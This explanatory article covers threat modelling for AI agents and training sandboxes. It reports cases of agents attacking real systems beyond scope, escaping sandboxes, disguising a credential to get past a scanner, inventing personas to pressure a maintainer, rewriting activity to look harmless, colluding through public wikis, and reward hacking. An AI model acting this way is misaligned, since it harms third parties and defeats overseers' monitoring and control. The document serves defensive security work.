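# Threat modelling for AI agent systems and sandboxed training environments

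## What is a threat model, and what are the systems being modelled?

A threat model is a written account of what an organisation wants to protect, who or what could harm it, the ways that harm could happen, and what the organisation does about each one. Security engineers write one for a bank's website or a hospital's records system, preferably before the system goes live, because a design flaw costs far less to fix at the design stage than in running software.

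Two newer kinds of system now need threat models too. An *agent* is a language model that surrounding software runs in a loop, letting it take actions through tools such as a web browser or a command line. A *training sandbox* is a closed computer environment in which a model is trained or tested, usually by running code. Developers train and test agents in these sandboxes. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's test sandboxes reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to a technical report OpenAI published the following month.

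### The four questions

Much of current practice follows four questions that Adam Shostack, a consultant who earlier worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014. His *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024) explains why he chose each word.

A team begins with "What are we working on?" and usually answers with a data-flow diagram, which shows components as boxes and the data moving between them as arrows. Shostack prefers "working on" to the common alternative "building" because "building" also covers everything already finished, which is harder to change, and the exercise then becomes an endless reopening of old decisions. He acknowledges in a footnote that some practitioners worry about threats that appear only when one looks at how the parts fit together, which his narrower question can miss. That worry matters for training systems,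 where one team may build the sandbox and another may run the services it calls. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* offers a workable compromise, in which a team models what it is developing and whatever that directly interfaces with.

The next question is "What can go wrong?" Microsoft recommends a checklist of threat types for beginners but puts more weight on questioning the design's assumptions. For instance, a team that assumes its open-source dependencies contain no malicious code should ask what would happen if they did. According to Microsoft's guidance, a well-written threat description includes the actor, the preconditions, the action and the consequences. For an assistant that reads its owner's email, the actor is anyone who can send the owner a message, and the precondition is that the assistant is also allowed to send email. The action is *prompt injection*,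 in which the sender plants text that the assistant follows as an instruction. The consequence is that private correspondence leaves the company.

In Shostack's account, the question "What are we going to do about it?" has four kinds of answer: mitigate the risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. The company could mitigate the risk by making the assistant ask before sending each message. It could eliminate this route by removing the assistant's ability to send messages, but that would also remove some of the reason for having the assistant. It might accept the risk for an inbox that holds nothing private, or transfer the loss to an insurer.

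The last question, "Did we do a good job?", began as a mechanical check that a diagram existed and that someone had filed the problems as work to do. Shostack now also looks at results over time, such as fewer or milder findings from penetration tests and incident reports. The wording is "a good enough job" in the *What is threat modeling?* section of the Threat Modeling Manifesto, which he wrote with fourteen other practitioners. He thinks that version suits newcomers but draws attention away from the long term, since it is hard to know what would be enough.

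### Assets, adversaries, boundaries and surfaces

An *asset* is something of value that needs protection. Microsoft's examples include cloud computing resources, machine learning models and their training data, and intangibles such as customer trust. An agent developer would add its credentials and the answers to its own tests. The developer should also list other people's systems, which a conventional inventory leaves out, because an agent with a network connection can damage computers its operator does not own.

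The usual idea of an *adversary* fits agents badly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives more than one definition of the term in its public glossary of security terms. The first covers a "person, group, organization, or government" that does harm or intends to. Another covers an entity that lacks authorisation to access or modify information, or that works to defeat the protections on it. An agent that gets round a control to finish its task meets the second of these definitions but not the first, because the second doesn't require a human adversary or an intent to harm.

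A *trust boundary* is a place where data or requests pass between parts of a system that its owners trust to different degrees. Microsoft's examples include the edge of a private network, a service's programming interface, a virtual machine and a container. A request that crosses a trust boundary often needs authentication (proof of who sent it) and authorisation (a check that the sender may do this), and the receiving side may have to treat incoming data as hostile. The textbook chapter *AI Threats* places a trust boundary between the environment where engineers experiment with models, which it marks as low trust, and the live production system.

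NIST's *attack surface* entry defines the term as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For an agent, this includes every web page, email and file it reads, since text alone can change what it does next. A training sandbox has a second, inward-facing surface made up of every service that code inside the sandbox can contact, and the boundary must also stop attacks from inside.

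### The parts of an agent system

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that act for people by calling tools in a loop. The *model* itself only turns input into output. It cannot open a file or send a message. The same prompt can produce different outputs on different occasions, which makes the model a poor place to put a security check. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a check refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can look for the 1% that it lets through. Conventional security relies on components that behave the same way every time, and they doubt that anyone can build provable defences on a component whose behaviour varies.

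The *harness* is the software around the model that passes it inputs, carries out its tool calls and applies rules to them. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that a practical agent is best understood as a model operating inside a harness, because the harness determines what the model can see and do. The harness caps the number of steps, the running time and the cost, can pause for a person's approval, and keeps a log. Its permissions are often layered so that a project cannot override a limit set for the whole organisation. These controls differ between products. OpenAI's Codex runs each task in a separate cloud sandbox with its own copy of the files, while Anthropic's Claude Code lets the user choose among modes that range from full autonomy to approval of every call.

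*Tools* are the operations the harness offers, such as searching email, running a command or loading a page. The model must read a tool's description to use it, so a tool from an outside supplier adds outside text to the agent's instructions.

*Credentials* are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a tool act on another system. In computer security, a *principal* is the entity that holds authorisations, and Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) calls it the unit of accountability. If an agent uses its user's login, the service treats the two as one principal, and its records cannot show which of them acted.

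A model can process only a limited amount of text at once and keeps little or nothing between sessions, so the harness saves notes, preferences and past results in *memory* and retrieves them when they seem relevant. A false or malicious note can affect work that begins long after the session in which it was saved. Many systems also include *other agents*. One model may plan and assign subtasks to several others, each with its own tools and permissions, and then read their reports as additional text.

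A single tool call shows how these parts work together. Christodorescu and colleagues use the example request "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". GitLab is a service where programmers store code and discuss faults in it. Suppose the agent has a dedicated tool for posting comments.

1. The harness gives the model the request together with descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model produces a short piece of structured text with the name of the tool, the issue number and the wording of the comment. Nothing has yet happened outside the model.
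3. The harness parses this text and compares the call with its permission rules. If the rules require approval, it waits for a person.
4. The harness attaches a credential and sends the request to GitLab. Here the call crosses a trust boundary.
5. GitLab checks that the credential is valid and permits comments, then publishes the comment. It has no means of checking whether the user asked for one.
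6. GitLab's reply returns to the harness, which logs it and adds it to the model's input for the next turn.

By the fifth step, colleagues are receiving notifications, and other software that watches the issue may have started a job. Deleting the comment reverses neither. The harness and GitLab can each stop a bad call without relying on the model's judgement, but the harness is much less able to do this when the agent works through an ordinary browser. The model then outputs clicks and keystrokes, and a rule written about clicks cannot easily distinguish posting a comment from deleting something.

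### The parts of a training sandbox

A training sandbox adds more components around the model. A *rollout* is one complete attempt by a model at one task. It starts with the *task*, which consists of an instruction and any accompanying files. OpenAI's tasks have included completing a spreadsheet and solving problems from ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity problems in which the model must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer called a flag.

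The rollout needs its own computer, which the platform supplies as a container or a virtual machine. A *container* is a confined set of processes that shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with its host. A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the host. Before the July incident, OpenAI gave each run a separate container and controlled its network boundary by other means.

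When the attempt ends, a *grader* scores it. An evaluation reports the score, while reinforcement learning uses it as a reward, which makes whatever behaviour earned it more likely. A grader checks only what its designers thought to check. For example, the public version of ExploitGym tests whether the model found the flag and whether it used the intended vulnerability. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version omitted the second test.

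Two services supply material from outside. A *package mirror* is an internal server from which containers install software instead of contacting public registries. OpenAI used Artifactory, a commercial product that it hosted itself. A *web cache* does a similar job for web content, under central rules about which destinations a workload may reach. With these services, a sandbox doesn't need its own internet connection, but a mirror that downloads new packages has one, so it can become a *transitive path*, a route to a forbidden destination through a permitted service. A mirror that serves thousands of supposedly separate rollouts is also a hazard because they share it. Half a century ago, Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimise the mechanisms that several users share, because each is a potential path for information between them.

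*Logging* has to cover more than the model's transcript. OpenAI lists poor attribution of network actions among the risks that its controls were meant to address, because a record that some container contacted the mirror is of limited use if nobody can tell which rollout was responsible. The containers run on the *cluster*, a pool of machines on which scheduling software starts and stops them. Administrative access to the cluster gives far more power than control of any one sandbox, because an administrator can alter the sandboxes themselves.

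This closed environment has openings because the tasks require them. A model that is learning to program must run its code and see the errors, so it needs a shell, the text interface through which programmers issue commands. It also needs packages that other people wrote, because most software depends on them. Web access is more debatable, and OpenAI varied it by workload, giving some tasks limited browsing and others no internet access. Blocking internet access can also make a task impossible. In a May 2026 training run, OpenAI unintentionally included an impossible spreadsheet exercise, which referred to files on Google Drive that the agent had no permitted way to fetch.

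Developers often run capability tests with production safeguards switched off to learn what a model could do if someone got past them. A deployed model usually sits behind classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. A cybersecurity test with the classifiers on would measure how well they block, not what the model can do without them. When OpenAI first disclosed the July incident, it said it had run the evaluation without production classifiers to estimate maximal capability.

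The argument covers safeguards that interfere with the measurement. It is much weaker for monitoring that only raises an alarm, because the score is unaffected until someone intervenes. The rest of the production setup falls somewhere in between, and leaving it out can matter a great deal. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production Codex harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) could cut the tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure during ExploitGym to less than one percent of the baseline, which used the lighter, generic prompts common in research. A developer would have to test whether such instructions also lower the capability score before keeping them on.

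### The design principles

*Least privilege* is the rule that each part of a system gets only the access its current task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error.

*Zero trust* is a design that authenticates and authorises each request separately, regardless of where it comes from. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) assume that an attacker is already inside the network, so a request from a neighbouring machine should be trusted no more than one from the public internet.

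*Isolation* separates a workload from its host, from other workloads and from networks, so that a compromise of the workload does not spread to them. Saltzer and Schroeder use "complete isolation" only for compartments between which no information or control can flow, so a sandbox with a package mirror is not completely isolated.

*Defence in depth* means using several independent controls for the same aim, so that one failure is not enough to cause harm. A related practice, *assumed breach*, is to design or test each control as if those before it had already failed. Independence is hard to achieve. For example, two firewalls that make an exception for the same package server will both fail if an agent takes over that server.

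## In what ways can an agent become a source of threat?

An agent can do harm without anyone hostile being involved, although Microsoft's guidance calls for every threat description to include an actor. An outsider may steer the agent, or its operator may have given it wrong or unclear limits. The agent may also break rules it knows to finish its task, and agents that their operator meant to keep separate may begin to work together. Real incidents often combine these causes, but it helps to distinguish them because a control that addresses one can have no effect on another. For instance, a filter that removes hostile text from an agent's inbox does not stop the agent from breaking a rule unprompted.

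### An outsider steers the agent

A language model receives the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and any web page it loads as one stream of text, and it has no dependable way to tell which of them it should obey. Prompt injection exploits this by planting instructions in text the model will read. The programmer Simon Willison named it in 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent safeguard. Training a model to ignore planted instructions lowers the success rate, but an attacker can keep rewording the text until one version works.

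Planted text is dangerous because the agent holds permissions that the attacker lacks. Security engineers call such a program a *confused deputy*, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. His example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. It had permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics, and that directory also held the billing records. A user without permission to change the billing file named it as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote the records. Every permission check passed because the compiler was allowed to write there. An email assistant that forwards its owner's correspondence to a stranger misuses its permissions in the same way. The mail server cannot detect this, just as GitLab could not detect whether a user had asked for a comment.

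In 2025 Willison offered a rule of thumb for spotting dangerous combinations of agent capabilities, which he called the *lethal trifecta*. The danger arises when an agent can see private data, reads text that a stranger may have written, and is able to send information out. An agent with all three can follow instructions in a hostile message to collect private data and send it to an attacker. Removing any one of the three blocks the theft. The rule is harder to apply than it looks, because even loading an image from an attacker's website can send information out. It also covers only data theft. An agent that reads untrusted text and can delete files can do damage without access to private data or an outgoing connection.

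An agent can also be a threat while confined to a sandbox. In *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories* (2026), Micah Miner, who writes about technology in schools, describes July findings by the company Pillar Security on coding agents including Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. In each case, the agent stayed inside its sandbox and wrote a file that a trusted program outside later ran. The design confined the agent's process but not the effects of its output. In Miner's example, the original instruction came from a README, the introductory file of a software project, so an outsider could use the agent to reach the user's computer.

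The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 involved one of the victim's own AI tools. *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarises Binance's 3 November report. In June, an engineer downloaded malware disguised as an installer for a popular AI coding tool. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, they compromised a second engineer's computer through a fake job interview. According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), on 20 October they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. They stole the money nine days later. The FBI attributes the theft to a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

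Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the techniques, which leaves unclear how the attackers misused the tool. They may not have needed prompt injection, because they controlled an employee's computer and could perhaps have given the tool instructions in his name. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post, in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools*, that the only new element was that the victim supplied the AI. He called the rest conventional, including an overly broad deployment permission, and said none of it required a model.

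If the tool could reach colleagues' machines that the engineer could not, it was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, and the remedy would be to give such a tool no more authority than the person it serves. If the engineer already had that access, the tool merely saved the attackers some work, and the remedy would be to narrow his permissions. Either way, a company needs a rehearsed way to withdraw access. Greig reports that Binance lost time during the theft because it had to improvise procedures for revoking authorisations.

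### The agent has wrong or unclear limits

In the summer of 2026, several organisations found that models they were testing had attacked real systems, though no outsider had steered the models. The testers had told them to break into something, but had either not defined the limits of the exercise or not enforced them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models a total of 122 times on two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an agent tries to reach protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of those runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that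 in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, but it set no rule about how to use the connection. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as is common in capability tests. OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models, adds that the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain what the agents could and could not do on the open internet. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope. That error cannot explain every case, since AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed.

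Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run. That implies nine runs out of 43 for Mythos 5 and one out of 35 for Sol, or roughly 21% against 3%. The gap may reflect a real difference between the models, but these percentages aren't good estimates of how often either one misbehaves, because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and reused accounts and files that earlier agents had left online.

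Anthropic's own incidents had a different cause. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its past cybersecurity runs for signs of internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes what Anthropic found in tests built by an outside company, Irregular. These were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden flag. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did. The prompt also placed no limits on where to look for the flag.

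In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | Runs | What it did to real systems | Response to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment by September |
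| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company that shared the fictional target's name, took credentials and user data, deleted records | Recognised the company as real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used one security company's credentials to enter its database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

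The models used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. Even so, when Anthropic contacted the organisations affected by the three incidents it had found in July, neither of the two it could reach had noticed anything.

Irregular also worked for other developers. On 29 July it told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had exploited a real website during a similar exercise, again because the fictional target's name matched a real domain and the environment had an unintended internet connection. It reported related incidents at other laboratories too. One supplier's mistake had therefore affected several developers, and each could have carefully diagrammed its own systems without finding it.

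Miner calls a statement such as "this tool has no internet access" a description, and the firewall rule a configuration. The obvious defence is to test the configuration before a run instead of trusting the description. A false description may also cause harm itself, because a model that has read that it is offline can explain any real website it finds as part of the simulation.

Clearer instructions help, but their effect fades quickly. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The original run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so an instruction at the top of the prompt would have been very far back by the end. Operators should write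 down the scope, but something outside the model has to enforce it. AISI has reached a similar view and now wants its evaluators to justify internet access each time they grant it.

### The agent pursues its task by forbidden means

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. It can make a model appear more skilled than it is, and it becomes a security problem when it involves bypassing access controls. If a model finds the answer in a protected file and scores well, reinforcement learning will tend to train it to look for protected files. A training run also contains so many rollouts that a model will probably find even an obscure weakness by chance.

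*Let It Flow* (Weixun Wang et al., 2025) describes an early case involving ROME, an agent model developed at Alibaba. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the team's training servers. The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but when they compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records, they found that the agent's own tool calls were responsible. The agent had opened a connection to an outside address and had used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in the prompts or needed for the tasks. Filters on incoming traffic do little to stop a connection that starts on the inside. Reward hacking may not be quite the right name for this behaviour, since mining would not obviously have raised the agent's score. The paper describes it as a side effect of tool use under reinforcement learning.

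OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff gave it a public benchmark in which participants compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the benchmark's own instructions, which asked participants to submit through GitHub. The sandbox was supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked, but this one found a weakness in the sandbox after an hour of trying and published the result.

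The effect resembled prompt injection because the benchmark's instructions, which the model read during the task, overrode a limit set by its user, although nobody had planted them to deceive the model. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it. Several later record-breaking entries cite the method, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same benchmark.

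In another task the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked its first attempt because the command contained a credential. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner did not recognise it, and told the user why. OpenAI's controls rested on the assumption that each action could be judged separately, but here each step could look acceptable even though no one would have approved the whole sequence.

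OpenAI paused internal deployment. It trained the model to retain instructions better over long runs and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session until the user has looked at it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. That judgement seems generous in at least one case. The model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on its machine, and the command did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI has since restored limited access and, as of 20 July, had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks.

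Anthropic has some experimental evidence that training on flawed tasks may contribute to this behaviour. It built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack in which the model could not complete its task honestly. None of eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to hack rewards did so in 38% of runs. This supports the view that reward hacking can generalise into attacks on other people's systems, although the exploits were deliberately easy and the researchers had made the model unusually prone to hacking.

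The evidence from ordinary training is less clear. Anthropic found that about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes involved reckless, dishonest or destructive acts that the model excused on the grounds that the website or application was fake. Some of these tasks were broken, with the intended solution unavailable, and the model guessed passwords or bypassed logins. But this behaviour became less common during training, which counts against the simple explanation that the rewards were teaching it. Anthropic did find that training on tasks that reward only accepting failure reduced the tendency to reason towards a convenient conclusion. It had left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's training, partly because employees found the model more usable without them, and it now calls that a mistake.

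A defender has to assume that the agent will look for a way around any rule that blocks its task, and the agent's own explanation may be a poor guide to what it is doing. In the incident described above, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only around 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. However, hiding the reasoning everywhere would be a mistake, since the same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had identified the harm in its written reasoning.

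### Separate agents begin to act together

In May 2026, OpenAI agents were doing timed web-search exercises in an environment that was supposed to let them read the internet but not write to it. They discovered that they could edit DSEWiki, an obscure German-language wiki about programming, and began leaving messages there for one another. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026), which draws on Reuters' reporting, cites Reuters' count of more than 15,000 edits and outside researchers' estimate of roughly 17,000 suspected agent edits. The agents exchanged answers, discussed technical problems and shared ways of getting round restrictions. When the wiki's administrator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ".

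The assumption that reading and writing are separate on the web failed. Every request to read a page sends some information to the site, and the site's software determines what happens to it. A sandbox that lets an agent read web pages therefore also lets it send some information. Whether the agent can leave a lasting message depends on how thousands of unfamiliar websites handle its requests.

Other agents have found each other in similar ways. In AISI's evaluation, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub credential that a competing laboratory's agent had left in public. Nobody had built a channel between the two models. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents had also left notes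 for each other on an internal package server.

The agents need not have planned this as a group. Copies of one model working on the same task tend to look in the same places, so one copy has a good chance of finding a note left by another. Suppose that each of 1,000 isolated rollouts has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way round some restriction. On average, one rollout will find it, and the chance that at least one does is about 63%. If that rollout can leave a note that all the others read, several hundred may use it. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how a weakness that looks too rare to matter in a single run can matter a great deal across a training cluster.

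Shared notes also make the results less reliable, because agents that trade answers no longer provide independent measurements of what a model can do. In training, they may be rewarded for copying. A threat model should therefore list every place where one rollout can leave something that another can read, including places on the public internet. Operators can restrict which destinations agents can reach and check whether supposedly read-only tools can write. They should also compare logs across rollouts, since a pattern spread over many runs may be invisible in any one of them.

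### Rogue or misconfigured?

Anthropic has explained its incidents in two different ways. In July it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", arguing that the models had a false belief about their surroundings that was arguably reasonable given what they had read in the prompt. In September it withdrew much of this. It said that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed. It also identified two faults in the models themselves, recklessness and biased reasoning, by which it meant reading evidence selectively to justify carrying on.

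The experiments behind this change mainly concern Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident in isolation, and the copies classed 79% of them as likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement for about 1% of its actions. In another test, researchers replayed the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the malicious package, and added evidence that its surroundings were real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. Telling the model explicitly that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet did stop it from publishing the package by the original route. The false belief was therefore part of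 the explanation, but the model was also willing to proceed despite considerable doubt.

Others put more weight on the people running the tests. Willison (2026) described the AISI case as the institute accidentally attacking other organisations during an evaluation. Miner traces the initial failure in Anthropic's incidents to a mismatch between the conditions described in the prompt and what the network allowed, but notes that Anthropic does not excuse the model. Kok Tin Gan, who heads the security firm NyxLab, told PBS in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that nobody should be surprised when an AI with a goal and a free choice of methods goes outside the intended scope. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures were a stunt to advertise powerful products. The AISI case gives reason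 to doubt this, because a public body with nothing to sell reported similar behaviour and GitHub confirmed violations of its terms.

Misconfiguration explains how the models in Irregular's tests reached the internet, and Anthropic still believes that those incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Misconfiguration is a much weaker explanation for AISI's evaluation, where the connection was intentional, or for OpenAI's long-running model, which broke through a restriction that was in place. It also cannot explain why models differ so much under similar conditions. In Anthropic's simulated version of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5. Those rates are probably too high as predictions, because the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour,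 but the comparison between models is still informative.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, and AISI likewise concluded that its agents were trying to solve the challenge. Calling these agents "rogue" therefore goes too far if it implies that they had aims of their own. Deception is harder to rule out. Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in its incidents. In AISI's test, however, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone publicly questioned the malicious code. AISI says it cannot yet be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Anthropic has engaged METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate its incidents, and AISI also intends to arrange a review by METR.

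A practical threat model records the open connection and the agent's willingness to misuse it as separate weaknesses, each with its own fix. How a developer classifies an event also affects what outsiders learn about it. OpenAI classed the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident and disclosed it promptly. It classed the wiki activity, which began in May, as misalignment similar to behaviour it had already disclosed, and the details became public through outside researchers and Reuters. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it needs to expand its disclosure practices for misalignment.

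## How does an organisation draw up a threat model for agents?

An organisation usually starts with a diagram of its system and a list of threat types to check against each part. The best-known list is STRIDE, which Microsoft introduced for conventional software. It fits agents less well, because an attack on an agent often runs through several parts that each behave as designed. Security engineers have proposed several additions since 2025, but there is little evidence yet about which finds the most threats.

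### STRIDE

A team using STRIDE first draws a data-flow diagram. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of element in a basic diagram: external entities (people and systems outside the one under study), processes, data stores, and the data flows between them. The team goes through these elements and considers six classes of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE. The examples below are for a coding agent that works through a company's tickets (fault reports and change requests).

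| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A stranger files a ticket under an employee's name |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Someone alters a package before the agent installs it |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when no record can prove it | The agent and a developer share a login, so nobody can show which of them deleted a file |
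| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people who should not see it | The agent copies a password into a public ticket |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | A huge attachment uses up the agent's computing budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining permissions that nobody granted | A customer who may only file tickets gets code released |

STRIDE has rules about which classes of threat to consider for each element. For a data store, for example, analysts check for information disclosure. The rules make the method fairly easy to learn, but Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite an earlier study by Riccardo Scandariato and others, which found that STRIDE was relatively slow and that analysts using it overlooked threats.

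Agents also fit the diagram badly because, as the security company Bishop Fox points out, an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. One part of the system may treat it as a trusted insider while another should treat it as a possibly malicious outsider.

More seriously, every element can pass its review while the system as a whole is unsafe. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) illustrates this with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that became public in 2025. A reviewer could have approved each element, because access to the mailbox was authenticated, the retrieval system filtered what it fetched, access to the model was controlled, and the tools were on an approved list. Yet hostile text in a single email could make the assistant send private data out of the company, even if the user never opened the email. The designers had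 assumed that retrieved text would serve only as information. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

A team can keep the six STRIDE classes, provided that it also applies them to sequences of steps. Information disclosure describes the outcome of EchoLeak well, and Schneider accepts that a team would see the problem if it applied STRIDE to the whole path. A careful analyst might also have marked the flow from the mailbox to the model as a trust boundary.

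### What the newer methods add

MAESTRO divides an agent system into layers so that a team can check it hasn't missed one. Huang (2025) introduced it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The original seven layers are foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. The team lists the threats in each layer, then looks for chains of threats that cross layers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open review in June, has ten layers in three groups and gives more prominence to matters that affect the whole system, such as identity and monitoring.

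Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, built MAESTRO into a program that scans source code. They ran it on an example agent with five tools and found nine threats. Four were medium-severity cases of unchecked data passing between components. A busy team might well have left these for later, but together the four formed a path from a user's message to the command line, the database and an outgoing notification service.

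The program can also run on every proposed code change and report only the threats that the change adds. This is useful because giving an agent one new tool can make the existing threat model wrong. But the program covers only the first three of the seven layers, since it reads code and not network settings. It probably would not have detected the open internet connection in the tests that Irregular built for Anthropic.

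OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, provides common names for the threats a team finds. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, covers hijacked goals, misused tools, abuse of identity and privilege, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. A team can use the list as a reminder to consider its suppliers, but the list doesn't show where to look in the team's own system. In May 2026 OWASP linked each risk to requirements in AIUC-1, a standard against which outside auditors certify agents. As Schneider notes, OWASP warns that a link shows "relevance, not sufficiency", and OWASP identified eight gaps in the standard, so a company could pass an audit with an attack path still open.

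Schneider's own method begins with scenarios. He divides an agent system into five zones: inputs, planning, tool execution, memory, and communication between agents. The team picks an entry point, assumes an attacker controls it, and follows the effects from zone to zone. At each step, the team considers what could go wrong, which control would prevent it, and what would happen if that control failed.

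The team then draws the most serious scenarios as *attack trees*, with the attacker's goal at the top and the conditions for reaching it on the branches below. Some conditions are alternatives, while others must all hold at once. If a theft requires hostile text, access to a secret and a way to send the secret out, reliably removing any one of these prevents it. If there are three ways to send the secret out, the team has to close all three to prevent the theft by that route. Schneider's *Every Component Passed Review* also recommends treating each agent as a possible adversary. The team writes down what the agent could reach, both if it went wrong by itself and if somebody turned it against its user.

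Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, classify failures by the boundary at which separation first breaks down. The five boundaries are between the user and the agent, the agent and its tools, the agent's decisions and their execution, one agent and another, and the whole system and its environment. Prompt injection and tool misuse, which an ordinary list treats as separate threats, may share an origin in this scheme if the agent treated one tool's output as an instruction and then misused another tool. Knowing the origin helps a team decide where to put its strongest control. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that many cases involve several boundaries, so identifying the first takes some judgement.

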